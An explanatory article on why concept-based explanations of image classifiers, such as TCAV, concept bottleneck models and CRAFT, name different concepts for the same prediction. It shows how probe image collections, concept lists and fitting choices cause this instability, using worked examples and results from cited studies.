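# Why explanations of the same image prediction name different visual concepts, and how to measure the instability

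## How an image prediction is explained with named concepts

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The scores are computed from millions of learned numbers that have no readable labels, so researchers have developed methods for explaining predictions in terms people understand. Many of these methods produce heatmaps, which mark the regions of the picture that most affected the score. A concept-based explanation instead lists visual concepts with ordinary names (bed, stripes, curved beak), usually with a weight for each.

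The list of concepts used to explain a prediction depends not only on the classifier and the image, but also on the example images supplied, the concepts allowed to appear, the random samples drawn and the fitting procedure. Two lists for the same image and classifier can therefore name different concepts, even when each looks sensible on its own.

### The bedroom photo

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) opens with a photo that a scene classifier labels "bedroom". The explanation begins +4.2 bed, −1.5 coffee-table, +1.3 sky, −1.3 sofa, and continues through 37 concepts to −0.1 flower. A positive weight means that the concept's presence counts towards "bedroom", and a negative weight means that it counts against. The high weight for bed is unsurprising. The positive weight for sky is harder to explain, unless sky is visible through the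 windows, and wall has a weight of −0.3 although bedrooms have walls.

The reader sees only this explanation, but producing it took several choices. The classifier is a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, trained on the Places365 photo collection to distinguish 365 kinds of scene. To explain its predictions, Ramaswamy and colleagues needed other photos in which people had already marked the objects, and few such collections exist. They used two, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Only concepts the annotators had marked could appear in an explanation. The researchers then chose a fitting method, randomly split the images into 60% for fitting, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, and picked a setting that controls how many concepts remain. The photo itself does not require an explanation with 37 concepts. For a later study with human participants, the researchers varied this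 setting to get lists of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts.

### A linear model on concept labels

The bedroom weights come from a linear model that imitates the classifier. It starts from probe images: pictures, usually not from the classifier's training set, in which people have marked which concepts are present. For each probe image $x$, write the marks as a list $A(x)$ of $K$ zeros and ones, one per concept. Run the classifier on every probe image and record the class $\hat{y}$ that it predicts. Then fit a linear model that predicts $\hat{y}$ from $A(x)$ alone. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, an earlier paper from the same Princeton group, write the fitting problem as

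$$\min_{W}\ \sum_i \text{CrossEntropy}\big(\hat{y}_i,\ W^\top A(x_i)\big) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_1 .$$

The cross-entropy term grows when the linear model gives a low probability to the class the classifier predicted. The second term sums the absolute values of the weights $W$ and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer concepts in the explanation. The target is the classifier's output, even when it differs from the true scene.

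A class's score for a photo is the sum of the weights of the concepts present, plus a constant. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained this to their study participants using the class "golf course", whose weights were +2.61 grass, −1.94 building, +1.85 sky, −1.75 wall, +1.03 person and −0.87 road, with a constant of 3.71. A photo with only grass and sky from this list scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. A photo with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78 for "golf course" and 5.83 for "street", so the explanation predicts that the classifier will output "street".

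This method does not examine the inside of the network. It gives a concept weight because the concept's label correlates with the prediction across the probe images, whether or not anything inside the network responds to that concept. *ELUDE* reports how many of a scene classifier's predictions the concept labels can reproduce. For a version of the classifier with two outputs, indoor and outdoor, six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building, ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of predictions. For sixteen groups of scenes, the concept labels reproduced 46.2%. Because probe images differ from training images, the fair comparison is with a linear layer refitted on the network's own internal features using the same probe images, rather than with 100%. That layer matched 97.7% of predictions in the two-way case and 78.0% in the sixteen-way case. The 46.2% is an average over very unequal groups. The concept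 model recovered 99.0% of the "home/hotel" predictions and 0.0% of those in seven other groups. It still assigns weights for those seven (to sky, tree and seat for indoor transport), and some are reasonable, since sky lowers the score of indoor scenes. But a reader who saw only the weights could not know that they reproduce none of the predictions in those groups.

### Concept vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that does use the network's internals. A network computes in layers. For each image, a layer outputs a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. In the notation of *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026), $h_\ell(x)$ is the point for image $x$ at layer $\ell$,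 and $g_{\ell,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns that point into the score of class $k$.

1. Gather images that show the concept, say striped things. Kim and colleagues got by with as few as 30 from a search engine.
2. Draw a set of reference images at random.
3. Compute the activations of both sets at layer $\ell$ and fit a linear classifier that separates them. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples, is the concept vector $v_C$.
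4. For the image to be explained, compute how fast the class score rises when its activations move a little way along $v_C$.

The result of the last step is the concept sensitivity,

$$S(x) = \nabla g_{\ell,k}\big(h_\ell(x)\big)\cdot v_C ,$$

where the gradient $\nabla g_{\ell,k}$ lists how strongly the score reacts to each activation. A positive $S(x)$ means that more of the concept would raise the class score of this image; a negative one means it would lower it. An example with invented numbers shows how much hangs on the direction of the vector. Suppose the layer has only two activations and the gradient for a photo is (2, −1). With the concept vector (0.6, 0.8), $S(x)$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Turn the vector by about 21 degrees, to (0.28, 0.96), and $S(x)$ becomes 0.56 − 0.96 = −0.4. The photo and the classifier are the same and the sign has flipped. Real concept vectors do move, because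 a new random draw of reference images gives a new boundary.

From the sensitivities of many images Kim and colleagues then compute the TCAV score, the share of a class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|},$$

with $X_k$ the set of images of class $k$. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes nearly every image of the class towards the class, and 0.5 means no consistent direction. The score ignores how large the sensitivities are. Any set of images, even a meaningless one, yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues recompute the vector against fresh random images, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5.

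### Concept bottleneck models

Both methods so far explain a classifier that has already been trained. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead builds the concepts into the classifier. The model has the form $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where a network $g$ predicts the concepts from the image and $f$ predicts the class from those predicted concepts alone. In the bird experiment, $g$ outputs values for 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and $f$ is a single linear layer that chooses among 200 species. The contribution of concept $j$ to species $k$ in one photo is then $w_{kj}\,\hat{c}_j$, a learned weight times the value that $g$ predicts for that photo. In the other experiment, on knee x-rays, $f$ is a small three-layer network, so a concept's contribution is not a simple product. A user can still edit a predicted concept, such as by switching off "bone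 spur", and see how the predicted grade changes.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. One can train $f$ on the true concept labels and $g$ separately; train $g$ first and then $f$ on its predictions; or train both together with a weighting between concept errors and class errors. Joint training did best of the three on birds, misclassifying the species in 19.9% of cases, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Its drawback is that it lets the model distort a concept to predict species better. The annotators' concept labels for the bird photos were also noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, including one whose wings are out of sight.

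This design computes the class score from the named concepts, so it shows how concepts lead to a class but not how pixels lead to concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined the step from pixels to concepts and reported that the predicted concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Later work has loosened the design in two ways, both described in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). A 2023 method converts one layer of an ordinary trained network into a bottleneck using a small set of concept-labelled images. Side channels let information reach the class prediction without passing through any concept, so the named concepts account for only part of the score.

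### Discovered concepts, named afterwards

All three approaches need someone to specify the concepts in advance. The alternative is to search the activations for recurring directions and interpret them afterwards. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, which cuts the images of one class into segments at several resolutions, groups segments whose activations lie close together, removes outliers and scores each group with TCAV. Every step has adjustable settings. The interactive tool in *ConceptExplainer* (2022) runs ACE with defaults of 50 images per class, 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, one particular layer and 10 groups, all of which the user can change.

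Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replace the grouping with a factorisation. They take the images that the classifier assigns to a class, cut random crops from them and stack the crops' activations into a table $A$ with one row per crop. Then they look for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0 .$$

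Each column of $W$ is a discovered concept, a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Each row of $U$ records how much of every concept a crop contains. For a new photo $x$ with activations $g(x)$, *CRAFT* keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the amounts $u \ge 0$ that make $uW^\top$ as close as possible to $g(x)$. These amounts describe what the photo contains but don't show which concepts drove the decision, so Fel and colleagues estimate importance separately. They vary the concept amounts and measure how much of the resulting variation in the class score is due to each concept (its "total Sobol index"). *CRAFT* also draws a heatmap for each concept in a single photo. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which revisits *CRAFT*, reports that these indices picked out important concepts better than earlier estimates in tests on more than 100,000 images.

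The concepts in the dictionary have no names. A person names each one after looking at the image crops that contain the most of it, and different people sometimes choose different names. Fel and colleagues appropriately hedge when they write that the concepts for the class "chain saw" "seem to be" the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. In their best-known example, a network classified a photo of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel", and the two most influential concepts were named "dirt" and "ski pants". Someone else might have named them "grey ground" and "bulky white clothing", which would suggest a rather different explanation of the mistake.

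### One image or a whole class

Each of the four methods yields some quantities that belong to a single photo and others that belong to a class.

| Method | Describes one image | Describes a class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on concept labels | the weights of the concepts present in it | the full set of weights |
| Concept vectors | concept sensitivity $S(x)$ | TCAV score |
| Concept bottleneck model | weight times predicted concept value | the weights from concepts to class |
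| Discovered concepts | amounts $u$, heatmap per concept | Sobol index per concept |

The bedroom explanation fits partly in each column. Its 37 weights are for the class "bedroom" and would be the same for any other bedroom photo. Only the presence or absence of each object depends on the photo. Two photos with the same labelled objects therefore get the same explanation, even if the network's predictions had quite different causes.

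Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to cover entire classes, and they criticized explanations of single images because two pictures of the same class can receive contradictory ones. But a class-level score is less useful to someone who wants to understand one decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept's TCAV score falls from 0.7 to 0.5 between two runs. At least a fifth of the class's images must have changed sign, but we can't tell from the score whether the photo in question is among them. The score can also stay at 0.7 while a tenth of the images flip from positive to negative and another tenth flip the other way. TCAV scores and the weights of class-level linear models therefore give only indirect evidence about a single decision, whereas $S(x)$ and the contributions of individual concepts bear on it directly. Wenkmann and Garreau mention two later methods, CAVLI and Visual-TCAV,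 that adapt TCAV to single images.

### What stability is, and what it is not

Stability is the agreement between explanations of the same image and the same classifier when something in the explanation procedure changes. Researchers also use the word for several other properties, which *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. The review condenses the metrics proposed in 362 publications for scoring explanations into 41 groups. It separates Consistency, meaning that identical inputs get the same explanation when the evaluation is repeated, from Continuity, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Stability as defined here is a broader form of Consistency that also covers deliberate changes, such as a new set of probe images.

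Only two of the 41 groups measure Consistency, one by comparing different set-ups and the other by changing the method's settings, while 18 directly measure whether an explanation is true to the model. Dembinsky and colleagues note that both Consistency groups could plausibly be used on concept-based explanations, but that no such use has been reported.

If adding a little noise to the bedroom photo removes the sofa from the explanation, the change is a matter of Continuity. The network may have processed the noisy photo differently, in which case the explanation should have changed. Different processing can't account for a change in the explanation when both the photo and the network stay the same.

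Disagreement between explanations of two different classifiers is not instability either. Under some earlier frameworks, models trained on the same data should receive similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. The same reasoning applies to concept bottleneck models, since training one twice produces two classifiers, each with its own explanation. It makes sense to ask whether two of these models agree about a network only if both were converted from that network after it was trained.

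A concept vector can also respond to different patterns in different images. Kim and colleagues built a concept vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes. A vector named "CEO" may thus respond to suit fabric in one photo and to something else in another. Such a vector can badly mislead a reader even when it behaves identically in every run.

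Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the classifier computes. It depends on whether the named concepts are correct and whether important ones are missing. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a procedure that gave "bed" as the explanation for every photo would be perfectly stable without describing what the classifier computes.

Hold the classifier, the photo, the method and its settings fixed, and five choices remain that can each change the concepts named:

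- the example images, meaning the probe images with their labels or the pictures that define a concept;
- the list of concepts that the explanation may use;
- the random sample, above all the reference images behind each concept vector;
- the training run of the explainer, which produces a new dictionary each time;
- the people who mark concepts in images or give names to discovered ones.

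## How the choice of example images changes the concepts named

To test the effect of the probe images, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the network fixed, using the scene classifier from the bedroom example. They explained it with three methods, running each once on the labelled photos of ADE20k and once on those of Pascal. Any difference between a method's two explanations had to come from the photos, their labels or the explanation's fit to them.

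### Two collections, two lists

The linear model on concept labels gave the most readable result. The researchers listed the concepts with the largest weights for ten randomly chosen scene classes. Five of the ten pairs appear here.

| Scene class | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| arena/hockey | grandstand, goal, ice-rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
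| auto-showroom | car, light, trade-name, floor, wall | car, stage, grandstand, baby-buggy, ground |
| corn-field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness-stand | mic, book, paper |

Eight of the ten pairs share exactly one name, and the pairs for the hockey arena and the legislative chamber share none. Someone who saw only the ADE20k list would conclude that the classifier recognises a hockey arena by its seating and ice, whereas the Pascal list for the same class of the same network suggests toys on a road.

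The photos partly explain the difference. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. Lamps rarely appear in Pascal's pictures, so an explanation based on them is unlikely to give "lamp" a weight.

Base rates matter too. A concept's base rate is the share of images that contain it. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, or about 730 and 60 photos in the 60% of each collection used for fitting. The penalty $\lambda$ in the fitting problem turns this into a difference in the explanation. Concept $j$ gets a non-zero weight for a class only if

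$$\Big|\sum_i A_j(x_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\Big| > \lambda ,$$

where $A_j(x_i)$ is 1 if image $i$ contains the concept, $y_i$ is 1 if the classifier assigned the image to the class, and $p_i$ is the probability that the linear model gives the class without using concept $j$. Only images that contain the concept add to the sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in both collections the classifier answers "corn-field" five percentage points more often for dog photos than the other concepts predict. The sum is then about 0.05 × 730 ≈ 36 for Pascal and 0.05 × 60 = 3 for ADE20k. With $\lambda$ = 10, "dog" enters the Pascal explanation and stays out of the ADE20k one, although the classifier treats dogs identically in both.

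### Neurons that change their names

NetDissect, a 2017 method, names individual neurons. It marks the image regions where a neuron is most active and compares them with the outlines that annotators drew around each object. It scores each concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. It then names the neuron after the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

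Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 neurons using ADE20k and again using Pascal. Some names were similar, such as "plant" and "potted-plant" for neuron 9. Others were unrelated: neuron 239 was "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 257 was "tent" and "bus". About half of the neurons received very different names, but the exact count is 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix, with no explanation for the discrepancy.

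A neuron's name can change between image collections because a concept is more common in one than in the other, even when the network is the same. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 regions of each collection and responds to 60% of horses. If one collection contains 100 horses, the neuron is active on 60 of them and on 40 other things, so its IoU for "horse" is 60/140 = 0.43. If the other contains 5 horses, the neuron is active on 3 of them and on 97 other things. Its IoU is then 3/102 = 0.03, which is below the threshold, so the neuron gets another name or none.

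A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, so each collection could bring out a different one. The researchers checked for this by scoring each of the 69 neurons on both of its names, and found only 7 that passed the threshold for both. But the collections use different words, which weakens the check. Neuron 172 is named "car" with ADE20k and "bus" with Pascal, and its ADE20k score for "bus" is zero. However, the ADE20k label for a bus appears to be "autobus", since another neuron is named "autobus" with ADE20k and "bus" with Pascal. The zero may therefore reflect a missing label, whether or not neuron 172 responds to buses.

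### Accurate vectors that point in different directions

For TCAV, the comparison was between the concept vectors themselves. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 concepts with labels in both collections. To check that each vector could detect its concept, they computed the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. The mean AUC was 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal.

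The mean cosine similarity was close to zero, given as 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table. The 32 values in the appendix have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the figure in the text is probably the median, reported by mistake. Both the mean and the median correspond to an angle of about 85 degrees. The highest similarity was only 0.267, for "ceiling", while the values for "rock", "plate" and "sofa" were slightly negative.

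For comparison, the cosine similarity between two random directions in the 512-dimensional layer used here has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√512 ≈ 0.044. Eighteen of the 32 values lie within two standard deviations of zero. The average is clearly better than chance, but for more than half of the concepts, the similarity alone is not enough to tell that the two vectors were meant to represent the same thing.

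One reason both vectors can be accurate is that many boundaries separate the same images when the space has many dimensions. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted vectors for 148 concepts in ResNet50, a 50-layer network, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without. Every concept was perfectly separable in the training images. The data then do not determine a single best direction, so the result depends on the fitting algorithm. The direction was more constrained in the ADE20k and Pascal experiment, which fitted 512 weights to thousands of images and penalised large ones.

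Context probably had a larger effect there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one activation responds to sofas, a second to living-room furniture and a third to people lying down. In a collection of photos of whole rooms, furniture predicts sofas, and the fitted vector might be (0.3, 0.95, 0). In a collection of photos of people at home, people lying down predict sofas, and the vector might be (0.3, 0, 0.95). Each vector detects sofas well in its own collection because the context is a good clue there, yet their cosine similarity is 0.09. A high AUC on more photos from the same collection can't reveal the problem, since those photos have the same context.

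Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a detector can identify a concept from its usual context. They first trained an ordinary detector for a concept, such as horses, and collected 50 horse-free images that it mistook for horse images. They then trained a second detector to separate those 50 images from other horse-free images, so its training images contained no horses. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the second detectors identified the true concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary detectors and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for a concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. Some of that similarity comes from the method, because the second detector learns to reproduce the first one's errors. Some of the mistaken images may also show similar animals, such as cows, rather than just a typical setting, such as an empty paddock. Still, the second detectors reached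 74% accuracy without training on any examples of their concepts, which is a strong reason not to treat accuracy as proof that a vector represents its concept.

A linear classifier can also give weight to signals unrelated to the concept, which Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call distractors in *Navigating Neural Space*. If one activation contains the concept plus some noise and another contains only the same noise, the best classifier subtracts the second from the first. Its vector is (1, −1), even though the concept lies along (1, 0). A collection with different noise yields a different vector for the same concept. Pahde and colleagues propose "pattern" vectors, which in the simplest case run from the average activation of images without the concept to the average of images with it. These remove the distortion from noise but not from context, since the average horse photo contains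 grass. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that pattern vectors usually looked the same as ordinary ones when visualised. Vectors fitted to the outlines of objects captured less background, such as the water around boats and the roads under cars.

The ADE20k and Pascal vectors could yield conflicting explanations of a photo, but their low similarities alone don't establish that they do. A TCAV explanation depends on whether the concept sensitivity $S(x)$ is positive, and two nearly perpendicular vectors can both give a positive value. In the ResNet50 experiments, vectors fitted by different methods to the same images all gave TCAV scores of about 0.7 for "dog" across the dog breeds.

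### Missing labels and unused labels

A concept can be missing from an explanation because the image collection has no label for it, or because the label exists but the fit did not select it. The lists of concepts do not show which cause applies. "Grandstand" appears in the ADE20k explanation of the hockey arena but not in the Pascal one, even though Pascal has the label and its explanation of the auto-showroom includes it. The published tables do not show whether Pascal has a label for "ice-rink". If it does not, its explanation could not have included the most obvious feature of a hockey arena, and the weight had to go to labelled objects correlated with that feature.

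Across the ten pairs, 77 names appear in only one member of a pair. According to the paper's other tables, at least 30 of these names have a label in both collections, including "chair" for the legislative chamber, "wall" and "floor" for the auto-showroom, and "dog" and "water" for the corn-field. Missing labels therefore can't account for all of the disagreement. Some of the remaining 47 are differences in wording, such as "shelf" and "shelves" for the hardware store.

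The weight of a label that exists in both collections can change because another label is missing from one of them. If Pascal lacks "field", then "sky" and "dog" may take over its share of the corn-field prediction. Refitting both explanations with only the shared labels would remove this effect. The concept-vector comparison already avoids it, since all 32 concepts had labels in both collections and each vector is fitted separately. Its near-zero similarities are the clearest evidence that the photos themselves make a difference, though annotators may also have applied the same word differently.

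### Concepts that are harder to detect than the scene

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first detects the bed, then uses it to recognise the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked whether this is plausible. They trained linear detectors on the features of a ResNet18 for the concepts in Broden, a collection of datasets that includes ADE20k and Pascal. They then compared the detectors' performance with the scene classifier's performance on its own classes.

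The researchers measured average precision, which summarises a detector's precision (the share of its positive answers that are correct) over all thresholds. Precision tends to be lower for rarer things, so they normalised the figures as if every concept and scene class appeared in 1 of every 365 images. The median normalised average precision was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For the bird photos used with concept bottleneck models, normalised to 1 in 200, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

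The 7.6% is compatible with AUCs of about 90% because the two measure different things. A hypothetical detector that finds 80% of the images with a concept and wrongly flags 5% of the others would have a respectable AUC. But if only 1 in 365 images has the concept, its precision is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05 × 364), or about 4%. The 32 concepts chosen for the vector comparison were also relatively common.

The gap holds for the concepts that explanations pick. Another method, IBD, breaks a class down into concept vectors. The researchers examined its top five concepts for each of ten scenes and found that every scene had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which had a normalised average precision of 43.3%, all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

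A concept that the network detects poorly gets an unreliable weight, because the weight has to come from something else in the picture. Suppose the network ignores bathtubs and responds to tiles, which add 2 points to the bathroom score. In a simple linear regression on the label "bathtub" alone, the weight is

$$w_{\text{bathtub}} = 2\,\big[P(\text{tiles}\mid\text{bathtub})-P(\text{tiles}\mid\text{no bathtub})\big].$$

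In an invented example where tiles appear in 90% of photos with a bathtub and 10% of those without, the weight is 1.6. In a collection where the shares are 50% and 30%, it is 0.4. Under this formula, the weight measures how often tiles and bathtubs occur together in the probe images, even though the network doesn't use bathtubs in either case.

Ramaswamy and colleagues go too far in concluding that a correct explanation must use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. A network can combine weak evidence of a sink, a mirror and a towel into a confident "bathroom" prediction without detecting any one of them well. The comparison also favours the scene classes, because the classifier was trained directly on all 365 of them, whereas some concept detectors had little more than ten positive examples. Low learnability is a good reason to distrust a concept's weight, especially if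 the weight changes with the probe images, but the network may still use the concept.

### Negative images, position and layer

A concept vector depends on the images without the concept as much as on those with it. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Explaining Explainability*, using a ResNet50 they had trained to detect melanoma in skin photos. They fitted vectors for 12 clinical concepts, using 70 images for each. Accuracy was 50–65% when the negatives were random images and rose to 60–75% when they were images that experts had marked as lacking the concept.

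The better-scoring vectors had a different defect. The vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the vector for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", than to any other. Both had been contrasted with the same "absent" images, so both probably encoded the presence of any vascular structure. The TCAV scores did not reveal the problem, because irregular features counted towards malignancy under either choice of negatives, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of vectors could support an interpretation.

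*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking positive and negative examples from the same class. If both groups represent the class well, the other features of the class can't help to distinguish them, so the vector doesn't capture those features. This approach works well for an artefact such as a ruler that appears in some of the skin photos. It is less practical for "bed" in "bedroom", because bedroom photos without a bed are scarce and probably unusual in other ways.

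The concept's position in the example images also affects the resulting vector. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes in which they controlled what determines each class. When the example images had stripes only on the left, the vector represented stripes on the left. For a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", that vector had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ from that of random vectors. In the skin photos, the vector for dark borders was concentrated along the top edge. Randomly flipping the example images made the vector more accurate.

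Even with the same example images, a concept's measured influence can depend on the layer where its vector is computed. In the Elements dataset, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although its vectors were over 93% accurate at every layer. Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement on the direction of influence from 0, when the layers split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. The mean was 0.87 for a ResNet50 trained on ordinary photos, so the layers mostly agreed. But 14% of the scores were 0.5 or less, which means that at most three-quarters of the layers agreed. They also proved that vectors at two layers can have the same effect on every image only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats each time the vector is added to the input. A trained network is unlikely to meet that condition,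 so vectors from different layers are better read as different aspects of a concept than as repeated measurements of one thing.

### Later tests across collections

The ADE20k and Pascal results date from 2022 and concern one small network. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, a 2025 study of chest X-rays, fitted vectors for medical findings on two public collections, NIH and CheXpert. Averaged vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 within each collection but 0.41 across the two. Because agreement within each collection was so high, random variation is unlikely to have caused the drop, and the difference between the collections probably did. The similarity of 0.41 is still far higher than the 0.08 for ADE20k and Pascal. Chest X-rays from two sources have much more in common than two sets of everyday photos, but the studies differ in too many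 other ways for the numbers to be compared closely.

Adding more images from the same source solves only part of the problem. The random variation in a concept vector shrinks roughly as 1/N with N reference images, according to Wenkmann and Garreau, but a larger sample of ADE20k still has ADE20k's contexts. A large collection can even be the worse one for a given concept. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a limit on how far an AUC measured on $n$ probe images can stray from its true value, with probability $1-\delta$:

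$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,\rho(1-\rho)\,n}} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the concept's base rate. For "dog", at 95% confidence, this gives about 0.14 in ADE20k and 0.04 in Pascal. Pascal is half the size but has twelve times as many dog photos. Yan and colleagues also recompute explanations on random resamples of the probe images, to give each neuron a set of plausible names in place of a single one. Resampling ADE20k estimates what another batch of similar photos would have produced. It can't predict the result with Pascal.

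Work on newer systems has started to check this. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), which covers models that process images and text together, includes experiments designed to tell whether its detectors learned the concept or only statistics of the data.

### Should probe images match the training images?

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing probe images that resemble the ones the network was trained on. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the classifier's last layer on the probe images, as in the *ELUDE* comparison, and counted how many of the original predictions it reproduced. The predictions it missed reflect the mismatch between the image collections, not a shortage of concepts. For a scene classifier, the retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird classifier probed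 with test photos from its own collection, it matched 89.3%. By this measure, the ADE20k explanations of the scene classifier deserve more trust than the Pascal ones, but neither collection closely resembles the training photos.

The advice is hard to follow because few image collections have concept labels, and someone has to label every image in a new one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the labels can only cover concepts that people have already thought of and defined precisely.

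Matching the probe images to the training images also has a drawback that better labelling would not remove, because the probe images then contain the same coincidences. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which triangles were the only red shapes. The vector for "red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class was not defined by colour and the network made no mistakes on it. Matched probe images contain no red squares, so they cannot be used to separate "red" from "triangle". Similarly, when boats always appear on water, an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier recognises the boat or the water needs photos of boats on trailers, which the training collection may not contain.

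Choosing probe images is hardest when a model is used in a new setting. If a scene classifier trained on web photos is installed in a home robot, an explanation based on probe images like the training photos will describe how the classifier behaves on web photos. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that explanations only hold for images from the same distribution as the probe images. For explaining a single decision by the robot, this suggests using probe images from its own camera, even if they look nothing like the training set. The retrained-layer test is still useful there, since a low score would show that no explanation fitted to those images can capture much of the classifier's behaviour.

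## How the list of allowed concepts changes the answer

Deleting only "bed", which has a weight of +4.2, from the list behind the bedroom explanation changes the weights of the other concepts, because the linear model must then reproduce the same predictions without it. The weights also become unreliable when the list contains concepts that always occur together, or hundreds of concepts that have nothing to do with bedrooms. The formulas below are exact for ordinary least squares, which fits the class score by minimising squared errors, and approximate for the penalised model behind the bedroom weights.

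### A missing concept

Let $w_{\text{bed}}$ and $w_{\text{pillow}}$ be the weights when the list consists of these two concepts. Without "bed", the weight of "pillow" becomes

$$w'_{\text{pillow}} = w_{\text{pillow}} + w_{\text{bed}}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{bed},\text{pillow})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{pillow})}.$$

Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. The fraction is a difference in shares, as in the bathtub example, here $P(\text{bed}\mid\text{pillow})-P(\text{bed}\mid\text{no pillow})$. Suppose, for illustration, that "bed" has a weight of 4 and "pillow" 0.5, and that beds appear in 90% of photos with a pillow and 20% of those without. Deleting "bed" from the list raises the weight of "pillow" to 0.5 + 4 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 3.3. A reader of the new explanation would think the classifier relies heavily on pillows.

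When "bed" is removed from a longer list, its weight spreads over all the concepts that help to predict it. Each remaining concept's new weight is its old weight plus $w_{\text{bed}}$ times its coefficient in a regression of "bed" on the remaining concepts. If $w_{\text{bed}}$ is 4 and "sofa" has a coefficient of −0.3 because a sofa makes a bed less likely, the weight of "sofa" falls by 1.2, even if the classifier ignores sofas. The −1.3 for "sofa" in the bedroom explanation could have come from a bedroom feature that nobody labelled in the same way.

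An explanation can fit well even when a concept is missing from the list. Leaving out "bed", for example, worsens the fit only to the extent that the remaining concepts fail to predict beds. If pillows, lamps and blinds predict them well, the shorter list reproduces nearly as many of the classifier's predictions as the full list, but with quite different weights.

### Concepts that always occur together

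Suppose every probe image with a bed also has a pillow, and vice versa. A weight of 2 for "bed" and 0 for "pillow", or (2, 0), then gives every image the same score as (0, 2) or (1, 1). An L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, is the same for all three, at 2. An L2 penalty, the sum of their squares, is 4, 4 and 2, so it favours (1, 1). With an L1 penalty alone, the result can depend on the software. Coordinate descent, a common algorithm, starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them one at a time. It gives all the weight to whichever of the two concepts it reaches first, which may depend only on their order in the list.

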